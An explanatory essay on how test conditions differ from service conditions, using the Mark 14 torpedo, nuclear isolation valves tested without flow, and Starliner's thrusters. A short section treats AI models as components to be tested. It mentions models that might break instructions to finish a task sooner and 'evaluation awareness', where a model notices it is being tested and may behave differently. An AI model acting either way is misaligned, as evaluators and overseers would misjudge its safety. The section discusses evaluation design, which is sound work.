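# Testing safety-critical components under full operating conditions or simulated ones

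## What a full-condition test is, and what is used in its place

A safety-critical component is a part whose failure could kill people or destroy the system it belongs to. Engineers test such parts in broadly two ways before anyone relies on them. They put the real part under the conditions it will meet in service, or they build a cheaper and safer arrangement that stands in for those conditions. Most fields that deal with dangerous machinery use both. People have long argued about how much of each to use for valves in nuclear plants, spacecraft thrusters, tank armour and nuclear warheads, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same question with their models.

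### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Nobody had used it in combat, but the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had run it many times on its test range and considered it ready for war.

Newport replaced the explosive warhead with an exercise head for runs on the range. This head was filled with liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float and a boat could recover it. In practice firings, fleet crews set the torpedo to pass beneath the target ship so that neither would be damaged. The Navy avoided live shots mainly to save money. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, puts the price of one torpedo at about $160,000 in recent dollars, and writes that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at an actual target before the war. According to the Naval Undersea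 Museum, the Navy also feared depleting its small stock.

In combat the Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its setting and passed under ships it should have hit. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official wartime history of the Bureau of Ordnance (the Navy's weapons office, to which Newport answered), gives two reasons the trials had hidden this. First, the Bureau had raised the explosive charge in steps from 507 pounds to 668, and the exercise head no longer matched it. Second, the depth recorder measured water pressure at a point on the hull where the pressure was misleading, and the torpedo's own depth control had the same error, so the recorded depth agreed with the setting. Newport occasionally fired a torpedo through a net, which measures depth directly, but nets hang crooked in a current, and the staff discounted the net results when they disagreed with the recorder. By Cox's count,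 Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before net trials in the summer of 1942 settled the question.

Once crews corrected for depth, another fault appeared. The Mark 6 exploder, a secret device, sensed how a ship's hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field and should have set off the warhead under the keel. It often fired too early. In the summer of 1943 the Pacific Fleet switched the magnetic feature off and relied on direct hits, and then the duds became obvious. The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's course, and in a hard, square hit friction held it back. Newport had strengthened the pin's spring in the late 1930s for this very reason, and later increases in torpedo speed undid the cure. (Cox lists one more fault, a tendency to run in a circle back towards the submarine, which the Navy never completely solved.)

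During the war Admiral Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the Navy had tried it under conditions as close to battle as it could arrange. His order comes close to defining a full-condition test. A component's *operating conditions* are the loads, surroundings, duration, connections and users it meets in service, including in the emergencies it exists for. A *full-condition test* puts the real component under its operating conditions, or as near to them as testers can get and still measure the result. A *surrogate test* replaces the component, its load or its surroundings with something cheaper, safer or easier to measure. Every range shot with an exercise head was a surrogate test. A *fidelity gap* is a difference between test and service that could change the result, such as the weight of the exercise head.

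*Validity* is how far a test result supports a particular claim about real service, so no test is valid in general. Newport's range shots were decent evidence about the engine, poor evidence about depth, and no evidence that the warhead would go off. In *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, White and Tilney (2016) make a related distinction for American military spacecraft between meeting written requirements and being able to carry out the mission. They report that a number of missions met every requirement on the ground and then failed early in flight.

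A good surrogate test comes with *bridging evidence*, meaning data or theory which shows that its result carries over to operating conditions. Newport gathered a little by occasionally firing torpedoes with inert warheads, but did so too seldom to expose the problem. The car industry gathered better evidence for a laboratory corrosion test. According to Electronic Design's *Test Like You Fly* (2009), the test's developers spent several years comparing it with the corrosion of real vehicles, and found that 80 daily cycles in the chamber matched about five years outdoors. Calculation can also replace a test. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, a checklist for space programmes, recommends a realistic test for each fault that could end a mission but allows a suitable analysis instead. David Stringer, who directs NASA's Armstrong Test Facility, warns that computer models work well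 only where engineers can gather enough data to make them valid, so models need bridging evidence too.

A nuclear plant's licence rests on a *design basis*, the set of normal and accident conditions that a component must withstand. In weapons testing, a *full-up test* is a test of a complete system carrying its fuel, ammunition and working equipment.

### Where test and service differ

A test can be faithful in one respect and quite unlike service in another, so the word "realistic" hides a good deal. White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, rated each phase of a space mission separately on its environment, configuration, timeline and several other counts. For the ascent, engineers could reproduce the environment but not the configuration. For the phase in which the spacecraft finds the sun, it was the other way round. For components in general,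 a gap can arise in about six places:

- The article on the bench may differ from the one in service. It may be a prototype, an old version or a partial dummy, and even a repair can make it a different article. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, recount how two pins went into a Space Shuttle engine to plug damaged oxygen lines, without a new test firing. A pin came out in flight and damaged the nozzle. Of 19 pins that had come out in ground tests, 18 did so in the first firing, so one firing would probably have caught it.
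- The load may be simpler than the real one. Laboratories usually shake a part along one axis at a time while the machine holds it rigid in every other direction, and a vehicle does nothing of the sort.
- The surroundings may be too kind. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the coldest launch had been at 53°F. That morning's readings on its two booster rockets were 25°F and 8°F, and the commission that investigated found that the booster tests had not covered the full range of operating conditions.
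- Other parts may be missing, or present only as simulations. When NASA ran a laboratory module for the International Space Station on the ground with many of its systems working together, the main computers crashed. Gill and colleagues trace the crash to the software laboratory, which had simulated the data traffic inaccurately. White and Tilney remark that for some purposes an accurate boundary between components matters more than an accurate component.
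- The test may be too short. A spacecraft gets 60 seconds of noise in an acoustic chamber against an ascent of up to an hour, and four to eight cycles of heat and cold against hundreds or thousands in orbit.
- The people may be different, or absent. Newport kept the Mark 6 so secret that the crews who later maintained it barely knew it. A test range also has no enemy. Japan may have altered the magnetism of its ships to defeat the exploder, though *Torpedoes* calls the evidence inconclusive.

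Some of these differences are harmless, and a tester who tried to track them all down would never finish. The Aerospace Corporation's *Integration & Verification Planning* asks programmes to document the deviations that would affect the detection of a fault, which seems about the right standard. But testers have to know the fault to apply it, and nobody at Newport suspected that the recorder and the depth control were wrong in the same way.

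### Cost, danger and validity

The choice between a full-condition test and a surrogate is a trade-off among the cost of the test, the harm it could do, and the validity of the result.

Testing under full conditions takes time and scarce hardware as well as money. NASA fired the Space Shuttle's main engines on the ground 2,307 times, for a total of 228 hours. For a part with a long life, the time needed can be enough to rule out a full test. The bearings that turn the Space Station's solar panels had to last 30 years, and the programme had neither the time nor the funds for a life test of that length. In 2007, early in that life, the bearings became so hard to turn that the drive current exceeded its safety limits, and the operators shut them down.

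The danger is easiest to see in training, which tests people and equipment together. In September 1923 seven American destroyers ran aground at high speed during a night exercise, and the Navy cut back severely on realistic night training. The Japanese navy accepted the risk and continued to train at night and fire live torpedoes at target ships. It had several accidental explosions while developing its oxygen-fuelled torpedo, which proved far more reliable than the Mark 14. According to Cox, US cruisers entered the war unprepared for night fighting, though this was also partly because the Navy's tactical instructions told them to avoid it.

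A test can also harm the component. Gill and colleagues describe each exposure to a harsh environment as using up some of the hardware's life, which is why engineers hesitate to harshly test the unit that will fly. With a device that works only once, such as a torpedo, the unit that passes a full test is never the one that goes into service, so even the best test leaves a small gap between the unit tested and the unit used.

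More expensive and dangerous tests are often more valid, but harshness is a poor guide to validity. Engineers have long tested galvanised steel for trucks by spraying it continuously with salt water. A real truck dries out between wettings, and as it dries, a protective carbonate layer forms on the zinc. Continuous spray prevents this layer from forming, which makes the test less valid even though it is harsher.

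Full-condition tests can be less informative than surrogates, partly because people can afford so few of them. The Navy ran its only destructive trials of the Mark 6 in 1926, against an old submarine, L-8, and accounts of the results differ. *Torpedoes* reports that the first shot sank the hulk on 8 May. The Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* dates the sinking to 26 May, the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the station fired two torpedoes that day, and the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts one of the two as a failure. One success in one attempt and one in two are both compatible with almost any level of reliability. The Navy treated the sinking as proof and never repeated the trials before the war.

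A full test also happens in one place on one day. Newport ran most of its exploder trials, both destructive and non-destructive, at the same magnetic latitude, and the device later proved poorly suited to the Southern Hemisphere.

Full operating conditions can also make faults hard to measure. Combat is as close to those conditions as a torpedo can get, and it produced very poor data. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope, so submariners thought about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's analysts put the figure at no more than 2 percent. The faults also masked one another. Exploder faults could not show up when a torpedo ran far too deep, and some shots that passed under the ship by mistake did damage anyway because the magnetic feature happened to work. The Navy finally isolated the depth error and the weak firing pin with surrogate tests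 that each examined one fault. It fired torpedoes through nets to find their depth, and it fired them into a cliff and dropped inert warheads onto steel plates to examine the firing pin. The early explosions came to light in combat, and by Cox's account the case for switching off the magnetic feature rested on skippers' reports and decoded Japanese radio messages.

*Comparative Failure Analysis of Components Exposed to Multi-axis and Single-axis Vibration Testing*, by Brown, Paripovic and colleagues, reports the same problem in the laboratory. The team shook some circuit boards along one axis and others along three at once, which is closer to service conditions, until the chips' connections failed. In the ten runs fit for comparison, the boards shaken along three axes lasted longer on average, and their results varied much more. With only four three-axis runs, the team couldn't tell whether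 the boards really behaved differently or the machine had failed to reproduce the intended vibration.

### AI models as components

A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer has usually trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an *agent with tools* when a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser and a command line and lets it work in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Developers also add safeguards. A common one is a *safety classifier*, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

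The model is a component in roughly the way a torpedo's exploder is. It is one part of a system that also includes tools, classifiers, access controls and users, and its behaviour can decide whether the system does serious harm. An agent might break into computers that people depend on, or a user might get the model's help in making a weapon. A fault in the model is also present in every copy, as the depth error was in every Mark 14. Unlike the Mark 14, which endangered its own side by failing, a model can be dangerous because it works for someone who means harm. In that case, a half-hearted test of its capabilities will make it look safe.

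For that reason, testers distinguish two kinds of evaluation. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when testers bring out its full ability through prompting, tools and extra training, which are together called *elicitation*. A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when testers leave it to choose, for instance whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would finish the job sooner. Heavy elicitation helps capability evaluations but can easily spoil propensity evaluations.

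One surrogate is a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching real systems. Another is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks. When the concern is that a model could help a person do harm, testers try to measure *uplift*, the improvement in a person's success at a task that comes from using the model, and they may substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one. All six kinds of gap also apply to tests of models. For example, testers may examine an earlier version of the model, or one without its classifiers, in a network with no defenders, for hours when real use lasts months. Models also have a gap that torpedoes do not, called *evaluation awareness*. This is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, or its stated belief that it is, and it could change how the model behaves there.

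## Nuclear plant valves tested without flow

American nuclear plants had a problem much like Newport's with their motor-operated valves. For years, staff tested the valves by opening and closing them with no flow in the pipes, although some were there to stop a fast flow of steam or nearly boiling water. When researchers tested two of them against such a flow in the late 1980s, both needed much more force to close than the industry had assumed.

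### What the valve has to do

In a boiling water reactor, several pipes carry steam or hot water out through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. One supplies steam to an emergency cooling pump, and another feeds the system that cleans the reactor's water. Each has two isolation valves, and most plants keep both open. If a pipe breaks outside the containment, at least one of its valves has to close. *Issue 87*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file on this danger, cites a calculation for the emergency pump's steam line. A break would release 1,470 pounds of steam a second at first, then a steady 328 pounds a second until a valve closed. The steam could heat the rooms holding the other emergency pumps beyond their design limits, threatening the systems meant to cool the core.

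Most of these valves are gate valves, which close when a stem pushes a wedge-shaped disc down across the pipe and into a seat. An electric motor turns a worm (a screw-shaped gear), the worm turns a second gear, and a threaded nut converts the rotation into a push on the stem. As the stem meets resistance, the worm slides back along its axis and compresses a strong spring. Once the compression reaches a set amount, a torque switch cuts the current to the motor. In an ordinary closure, this happens when the disc wedges into its seat.

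The switch does not detect the disc's position. DeWall and Steele point out in *BWR Reactor Water Cleanup System Flexible Wedge Gate Isolation Valve Qualification* (1989) that it trips at the same spring compression whether the disc has reached its seat, hit an obstacle or met a heavy load from the flow. If technicians set the switch too low, the motor can stop with the pipe still partly open, and if they set it too high, the motor can overstress the valve.

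### The stroke test and the thrust equation

A code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers required plants to test these valves regularly. Staff timed each valve as it opened and closed, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe. The NRC acknowledged in *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-10, that this test exercises the valve and gives some measure of whether it will move on demand, and that a change in that time can reveal wear, especially in valves with direct-current motors. But the test hardly loads the disc, so it can't show whether the switch would let the motor push hard enough in an accident.

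The manufacturers couldn't produce enough flow in their own facilities to test the valves closing, so under operating conditions they tested only how the valves opened. Some valve experts believed that opening a gate valve under pressure took more force than closing it under flow, which would have made the opening test the harder one, but nobody had shown this. The NRC estimated that a break in the emergency pump's steam line would melt a core four times in a million reactor-years if both valves were sure to fail, and four times in a trillion if they were sound and failed independently. Uncertainty about whether the valves would close accounted for the entire millionfold difference.

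In place of a test, engineers had a calculation. Richardson (1993), in *Guidance for Inspections of Programs in Response to Generic Letter 89-10*, gives the usual equation for closing a gate valve:

**Required thrust = (valve factor × disc area × pressure difference) + (pressure × stem area) + packing load**

The first term is the drag on the disc as the pressure difference forces it sideways against the surfaces it slides on. The valve factor behaves roughly like a coefficient of friction. The second term is the force of the fluid pressure pushing the stem out of the valve, and the packing load is the friction of the seal around the stem. With no pressure in the pipe, the first two terms are zero, so a stroke test measures the motor against little more than the packing load.

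In an example with invented numbers, a valve has a disc area of 20 square inches, a stem area of 2 square inches and a packing load of 1,000 pounds. In an accident it must close against 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about the normal pressure of a boiling water reactor. An engineer assumes a valve factor of 0.3, when the real factor is 0.5, calculates that the valve needs 9,000 pounds of thrust, and sets the switch to trip at 11,000 pounds.

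| Test condition | Thrust needed if the factor is 0.3 | Thrust needed if the factor is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke test, no pressure | 1,000 lb | 1,000 lb |
| Low-pressure test, 200 psi | 2,600 lb | 3,400 lb |
| Pipe break, 1,000 psi | 9,000 lb | 13,000 lb |

In the accident, the motor supplies 2,000 pounds too little force and stops before the disc reaches its seat. The stroke test does not detect this shortfall, and the valve also closes easily at 200 psi. A gauge on the stem at 200 psi would read 3,400 pounds instead of 2,600, and the engineer could calculate the true factor from that reading, but only if the factor stays the same at 1,000 psi.

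The industry typically used a factor of 0.3. There had been some warning that this was too low. In 1980 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, ran valve tests at a Duke Power site, and in later work the manufacturer Westinghouse found that it had to raise its factors significantly. But the tests used stainless steel valves and steam, and they recorded only whether each valve worked, not thrust or torque. The German firm Kraftwerk Union had tested many types of valve at full flow, but it treated the results as proprietary.

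### The Idaho blowdown tests

The NRC therefore paid the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to run its own tests. DeWall and Steele bought two new six-inch gate valves of different makes, which they called A and B. Forty percent of the isolation valves on the reactor water cleaning systems shared valve A's basic design. The team cut each stem and fitted a load cell into it to measure the thrust directly. They heated water in a large tank, pressurised it with nitrogen to as much as 1,400 psi, and sent it through the test valve. Another valve in the loop then opened in about 0.3 seconds and released the water into the open air, as a broken pipe would, while the test valve took about 30 seconds to close.

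The team ran 14 of these blowdowns, ten on Valve A and four on Valve B. Valve A had an oversized motor so that it would close under any load and the team could take complete measurements. Valve B had a normal-sized motor, so it was a fairer test of the equipment plants had.

A valve factor of 0.3 was too low for both valves whenever the water was hot. A factor of 0.5 was barely enough for Valve B, and Valve A needed more when it closed against water only 10°F below boiling. When the team took Valve A apart, they found that its disc, which had twice as much clearance in its guides as Valve B's, had tilted and scraped along on a small patch of metal until the surface tore. DeWall and Steele acknowledge that ten blowdowns had exaggerated the damage, but the team could still tell from the wear where the extra force had gone.

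Temperature mattered as much as flow. In one set of trials, the team opened each valve against pressure without flow. With cold water at 1,700 psi, a factor of 0.3 was enough for both valves. With water at 580°F and slightly lower pressure, 0.3 was too low and 0.5 was barely enough. An engineer could therefore have tested either valve with cold water at well above the reactor's normal pressure and confirmed a factor of 0.3, which was too low for hot water. DeWall and Steele suggest that hot metal may boil off the film of water that lubricates the sliding surfaces.

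Valve B also had trouble at 1,400 psi, the pressure its motor and switch setting were meant to handle. The torque switch tripped when the valve still had a quarter of an inch to travel. The disc had moved far enough to seal the pipe, and the team saw no leak, but there was no margin.

It had come up short partly because the motor delivered less thrust than expected. When Valve B closed without flow, the switch tripped at 19,900 pounds of thrust. At 1,400 psi with full flow, it tripped at 16,500 pounds, a drop of 17 percent, although the torque from the motor unit had changed by less than 3 percent. The stem and its nut convert torque into thrust less efficiently under a heavy load, but the industry had treated that efficiency as constant. In the invented example above, the same loss would cut the available thrust from 11,000 pounds to about 9,100, which is barely enough even if the valve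 factor really is 0.3. A test without flow therefore overstates the safety margin in two ways, by understating the force the valve needs and overstating the force the motor will supply.

The report's abstract says that engineers cannot extrapolate from tests at lower loads to design-basis loads for valve designs that have not behaved linearly in a full test. Behaving linearly means that the thrust followed the shape the equation predicts. The report's summary leaves out this limit and rules out extrapolation for all designs, but the abstract's version fits the data better. Valve B behaved linearly, and a hot opening test without flow gave nearly the same factor as its blowdown did. For Valve A, none of the opening tests or lightly loaded closing tests showed any sign of the extra drag, and its behaviour even became linear again when the water was 130°F below boiling. However, an engineer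 can't tell which kind of valve a plant has until someone has tested that design under full load.

Testing two valves was enough to show that the standard equation can fail, but not how often it does. The NRC sponsored a second phase of tests and eventually concluded in *Issue 87* that many of the valves of concern lacked the margin to close against the flow from a pipe break.

The tests also showed how testing can harm a component. After the seventh test on Valve A, the thrust at which its switch tripped fell by about 10,000 pounds, from roughly 33,000. It recovered for one test and then fell again. The cause was a ring that holds the torque spring in place, which was almost a full turn loose. Technicians have to remove this ring to fit one kind of diagnostic equipment, and DeWall and Steele think somebody put it back wrongly after the tenth test. They couldn't fully explain the first drop.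 Something similar had already happened at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where an isolation valve passed several diagnostic tests. A burr on a thread then kept the ring from seating fully after a diagnostic test, which left the valve much weaker than its test records suggested.

### Generic Letter 89-10

In 1985 the NRC told plants to check the switch settings of valves in a few systems. It was drafting a broader letter when Idaho presented its first results in November and December 1988. *Proposal to Expand Periodic In Situ Testing and Surveillance Requirements* (Beckjord, 1989), a memo with a revised draft attached, shows how the results changed the letter. The draft called testing at or near the design-basis pressure the "only known technically acceptable method" of finding the right settings, but the letter sent in June 1989 called it the most accurate method currently available.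 NRC staff had also removed an attachment that described alternatives to full-flow testing, because they held plant owners responsible for choosing an adequate test. They lengthened the schedule from three years or two refuelling outages to five years or three outages, because they doubted that the industry had the resources to go faster.

For each safety-related valve, the letter asked the owner to work out the largest pressure difference in the plant's design basis, covering both normal operation and accidents, and to set the valve's switches to match. The owner was then to test the valve in the plant at that pressure or flow or, if this was not practicable, to document the reason and the alternative. The preferred alternative was a comparison with design-basis tests of other valves, either in a plant or on a prototype. Without such results, the owner could extrapolate from the best data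 available, but only until better data arrived. Every valve was still to have its stroke test.

The NRC's letter explicitly excluded recreating a pipe break in a plant. This seems reasonable, especially three years after a turbine test had destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl. But it meant that the isolation valves' design could be tested under the conditions of a pipe break only on a rig like Idaho's. Richardson later extended the reasoning to lesser dangers. If a plant could run a test only by challenging its own safety systems, the owner had a good case for calling the test impracticable. The NRC also did not ask for flow tests at the low voltage that a motor might receive in an emergency, because such tests might damage the equipment.

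An owner who found a valve short of thrust could raise the torque switch setting to give the motor more force in an accident, but the letter warned that this would also let the motor push harder every time somebody closed the valve with nothing in the pipe. The Idaho team had set Valve B's switch to trip at 18,000 pounds when they turned the valve by hand. When the motor closed it without flow, the final thrust was 22,000 pounds, because the motor ran on for a moment after the switch cut its current, with the disc already wedged into the seat. At 1,400 psi with full flow, the final thrust was a quarter lower. So the routine test puts more stress on a valve's stem and seat than the accident would, and raising the switch setting for the accident adds to that stress.

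The NRC estimated that each owner would spend 2,000 hours on its response, ten times the agency's first estimate. This included studying the options and writing the letters, but not the testing. The NRC had earlier ranked the problem by importance, using rough estimates of $1 million to test a sample of valves from the cleaning systems and analyse the rest, and about $8 million for the whole remedy. Those figures did not include the cost of replacing any motor units that proved too weak.

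### Borrowing results from similar valves

Plants could not test every valve under flow, so much of the programme came to depend on results from similar valves. Richardson set out how the NRC's inspectors should judge the use of these results. An owner could group valves that were alike in make, model, size, installation, condition, and the flow, pressure and temperature they would be exposed to, and that had behaved alike in earlier tests. The owner would test about 30 percent of each group, and at least two valves, at or near design-basis conditions, choosing where possible the valves that mattered most for safety or had the least margin. The owner would at least test the others without flow, using instruments to record the output of the motor unit. If one valve did badly, the owner had to consider what this implied for the whole group.

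The tests on the sample are bridging evidence for the rest of the group. They are good at exposing a fault that all the valves share, such as a valve factor that is too low for the design, but much worse at finding a single defective valve. If one valve in a group of ten is defective, a random sample of three will miss it seven times out of ten. Choosing the valves with the least margin improves the odds if the owner knows which ones they are. Apparently identical valves can also behave differently. In *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996), better known as Generic Letter 96-05, the NRC reports that some needed significantly less force than others in flow tests.

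ITI-MOVATS, a supplier of diagnostic equipment, had built a database from tests of valves under pressure, which plant owners could use to predict the thrust their own valves would need. NRC inspectors found that its predictions were sometimes too low. The company had pooled data from valves of different types and sizes, tested at different pressures.

By 1993 the NRC no longer considered 0.3 a realistic factor for gate valves of six inches or more under blowdown conditions, and expected 0.4 to 0.6. It was less sure about scaling up from partial tests. According to Richardson, nobody could yet say how close a test had to be to the design-basis pressure for its result to scale linearly. He suggested testing a valve at several pressures to see whether the results fell on a straight line. This is a sensible check, but it might well have missed Valve A's extra drag, which appeared during a blowdown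 with water close to boiling, a condition few plants could reproduce.

### Keeping the evidence current

By September 1996 plants had tested many valves with and without flow, and the NRC summarised the results in Generic Letter 96-05. Some valves had failed to operate properly during the tests. Others had worked, but engineers found from the measurements that they might have failed in an accident. These valves are a strong argument for measuring thrust even in a full test, since they would have passed if engineers had recorded only whether they closed.

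EPRI had meanwhile run a larger test programme, which confirmed Idaho's findings. EPRI also found that the force needed to move a gate valve can rise with repeated strokes before levelling off, so a valve that passes when new may later fail. The high-flow and blowdown tests damaged some of EPRI's valves.

Partly for that reason, the NRC did not make flow tests the standard way of rechecking valves as they aged. It had earlier complained that no plant had justified relying only on tests without flow. In 1996 it accepted a plan in which plants would use flow tests, or a calculation method that EPRI had developed and the NRC had approved, to establish how much thrust a valve needed, and then add a margin for ageing. Instrumented tests without flow, typically every five years or three refuelling outages, would check that the motor unit still delivered enough thrust. These tests are a more reasonable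 surrogate than the old stroke test because they can measure the motor unit's output directly. They still don't directly measure friction at the disc, so the plan depended on the margin for ageing being large enough.

In 1996, most American plants agreed to work on this together through the Joint Owners Group programme. Members tested valves in their own plants over five years to learn whether friction was increasing in different types of valve and different uses, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Because the data were limited and each plant had evaluated its results in its own way, owners were supposed to use the friction values only for the programme's own purpose, not as a general database for calculating the thrust of other valves.

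The NRC inspected how plants were managing all this in a programme that ended in 2022, and found some of the old mistakes. Some plants had used a generic valve factor even though their own valve's factor was higher, or had taken figures from outside sources without justifying them. Some lacked test data to support their assumptions about how much thrust a motor unit loses under load, the effect that had nearly caused a problem with Valve B. Some had not checked whether earlier evidence still applied to a valve after taking it apart for major maintenance.

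Some valves stop by position instead of torque. A limit switch cuts the current when the disc reaches a chosen point, and momentum carries the disc the rest of the way into the seat. Richardson warned in 1993 that such a valve might have enough momentum to seat without flow but not against it. Nearly thirty years later, inspectors also found plants that had no valid test or analysis showing that a setting made without flow would produce a tight seal with flow. The published findings don't give the number of plants. In many cases the inspectors judged the lapses minor because the valve had thrust to spare.

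## Starliner's thrusters tested apart from the spacecraft

The routine tests of nuclear plant valves left out heat as well as flow. The ground tests of the small thrusters on Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, also fell short, mainly because they applied too little heat. In June 2024, five of these thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station with its first crew.

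NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to develop two different spacecraft, so that it would still have transport if one had problems. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts Boeing's fixed-price contract at $4.2 billion. NASA set the safety requirements and let each company design and own its vehicle. As a result, NASA's engineers knew less about Starliner's propulsion than they traditionally knew about spacecraft that carried NASA crews.

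### The flight of June 2024

Starliner has a crew module and a service module. The crew rides in the crew module, which has its own thrusters for the descent. The service module carries small reaction control thrusters, which turn the spacecraft and nudge it in any direction, and some larger engines for bigger manoeuvres.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June. During the approach, the flight software detected low pressure in five of the service module's thrusters and stopped using them. Starliner temporarily lost six-degree-of-freedom control, the ability to move along and turn about all three axes. It could no longer move forward, so it could not dock, according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. Controllers in Houston told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls and, according to R&D World, reset the thrusters remotely twice. Four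 of the five worked again, and the crew docked. The investigators later praised this decision, because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days but kept Starliner at the station while engineers studied the thrusters. In September, after 93 days, it brought the capsule back empty. A thruster in the crew module failed to fire during the descent. Only one other thruster could do the same job, and the investigators wrote that losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard. The capsule landed safely. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

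In February 2026 NASA published a report by an independent team and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. A mishap qualifies if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected departure from controlled flight. NASA cited the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the cost had exceeded the threshold a hundredfold, which would make it about $200 million. The losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but Isaacman said he did not mean to compare Starliner's flight with them.

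### How heat choked the thrusters

NASA blacked out many of the technical details in the public report, partly at Boeing's direction. It has confirmed the outline, though. In September 2026 NASA attributed the loss of control to thrusters working outside the conditions they had qualified for, and traced their poor performance to a combination of the heat around them and features of their design. SpaceQ (2026) reprints the report's list of "most probable" causes: oxidizer turning partly to vapour, a Teflon valve part squeezing out of shape, and the number of firings that the guidance software demanded. A longer summary by New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, fills in the sequence:

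1. The thruster burns a fuel with an oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide. Sunlight warms the thruster, its own repeated firings send heat back into the valves, and the larger engines beside it add more.
2. Some of the oxidizer boils, and bubbles also form where the pressure drops locally. Vapour is far less dense than liquid, so less oxidizer reaches the combustion chamber.
3. The poppet, a Teflon part that seals the oxidizer valve, swells on contact with the oxidizer. As it gets hot and the valve keeps opening and closing, it squeezes outwards and narrows the path further.
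4. With too little oxidizer, the pressure in the chamber falls. The software takes the thruster out of use, because leftover propellant could otherwise build up and detonate.

This also explains why most of the thrusters recovered, at least partly, once they had cooled. In the one that never recovered, temperature readings suggested that the valve had opened, but chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of the normal level. The investigators considered debris and a broken poppet as explanations. NASA was still looking for the technical root cause of the failures when it published the report, more than 18 months after the flight.

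The fault came from several parts interacting. The heat from the sun and the larger engines was normal, and a thruster that fired a few times from cold might have worked perfectly. The flight's helium leaks were similar. Helium pushes the propellants out of their tanks, and it leaked from seven of the eight sets of pipes that distribute it in the service module. The investigators thought the leaks were most probably caused by seals made of a material that the oxidizer degrades, a problem that a test with helium alone might not reveal. They also found problems with the size and fit of the seals.

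### What the ground tests left out

Engineers *qualify* a design by putting a test unit through the conditions they expect in flight, plus some margin. They then run milder acceptance tests on each unit they build, mainly to catch bad workmanship. The evidence that the design works therefore covers only the conditions in the qualification tests.

According to New Space Economy, the thrusters' qualification tests differed from flight in three ways: testers fired the thrusters apart from the spacecraft, did not reproduce the heat from the larger engines, and actively cooled the thrusters between runs to save time. NASA's announcement of the findings mentions only "qualification gaps", and SpaceQ lists more representative qualification tests among the report's lessons. The cooling detail therefore comes from a secondary account, but it fits the failure well.

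Cooling a thruster between runs lets a team fit more firings into a day, but it also stops heat from building up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each burst of firing heats a valve by 15°C, that the valve loses 5°C before the next burst, and that the oxidizer starts to boil at 60°C. If testers cool the valve back to 20°C after every burst, it never gets hotter than 35°C, however many times they fire it. Without the cooling, it passes 60°C on the fourth burst, or on the second if the sun and the neighbouring engines have already warmed it to 40°C.

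People knew about the gap in Starliner's testing, whereas nobody at Newport suspected that the depth recorder was wrong. The Space Review reports that tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters' surroundings "could exceed qualification limits". NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight. The investigators wrote that it did so without resolving the question of heat, and that this misrepresented how severe the danger was. Tests at lower temperatures couldn't show whether the thrusters would work at higher ones, and they gave no good reason to call the risk small.

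### Warnings from the uncrewed flights

Boeing flew Starliner twice without a crew, which tested the thrusters in real flight conditions with the actual engines beside them, and thrusters failed on both flights.

On Starliner's first flight, in December 2019, the mission timer was wrong. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the guidance software could not calculate when to fire the engines to reach the right orbit, and the thrusters fired far too much. The spacecraft used too much propellant to reach the station, and ten thrusters failed.

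The timer error came from a different gap in testing. The trip from launch to docking takes about 48 hours, and Gill and colleagues report that Boeing tested the software for it in chunks instead of in one full run. Testing in chunks is quicker and makes failures easier to diagnose, but it can miss an error in one phase that causes damage only in the next. If the testers set up each chunk afresh, they may supply a correct clock reading that the spacecraft would not have had.

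In August 2021, a check during the countdown for the second flight showed that 13 of 24 oxidizer valves would not open. These were isolation valves in the pipes, separate from the valves inside the thrusters. Boeing replaced the whole service module, and Starliner flew in May 2022. It reached the station, but three of the thrusters at the rear of the service module failed on the way.

Isaacman wrote that the investigations of both flights often stopped after fixing the immediate cause of a problem, or accepted the problem as unexplained, and that some of the diagnoses were wrong. The ten failures in 2019 may have been especially easy to explain away because the timer error had made the thrusters work much harder than planned.

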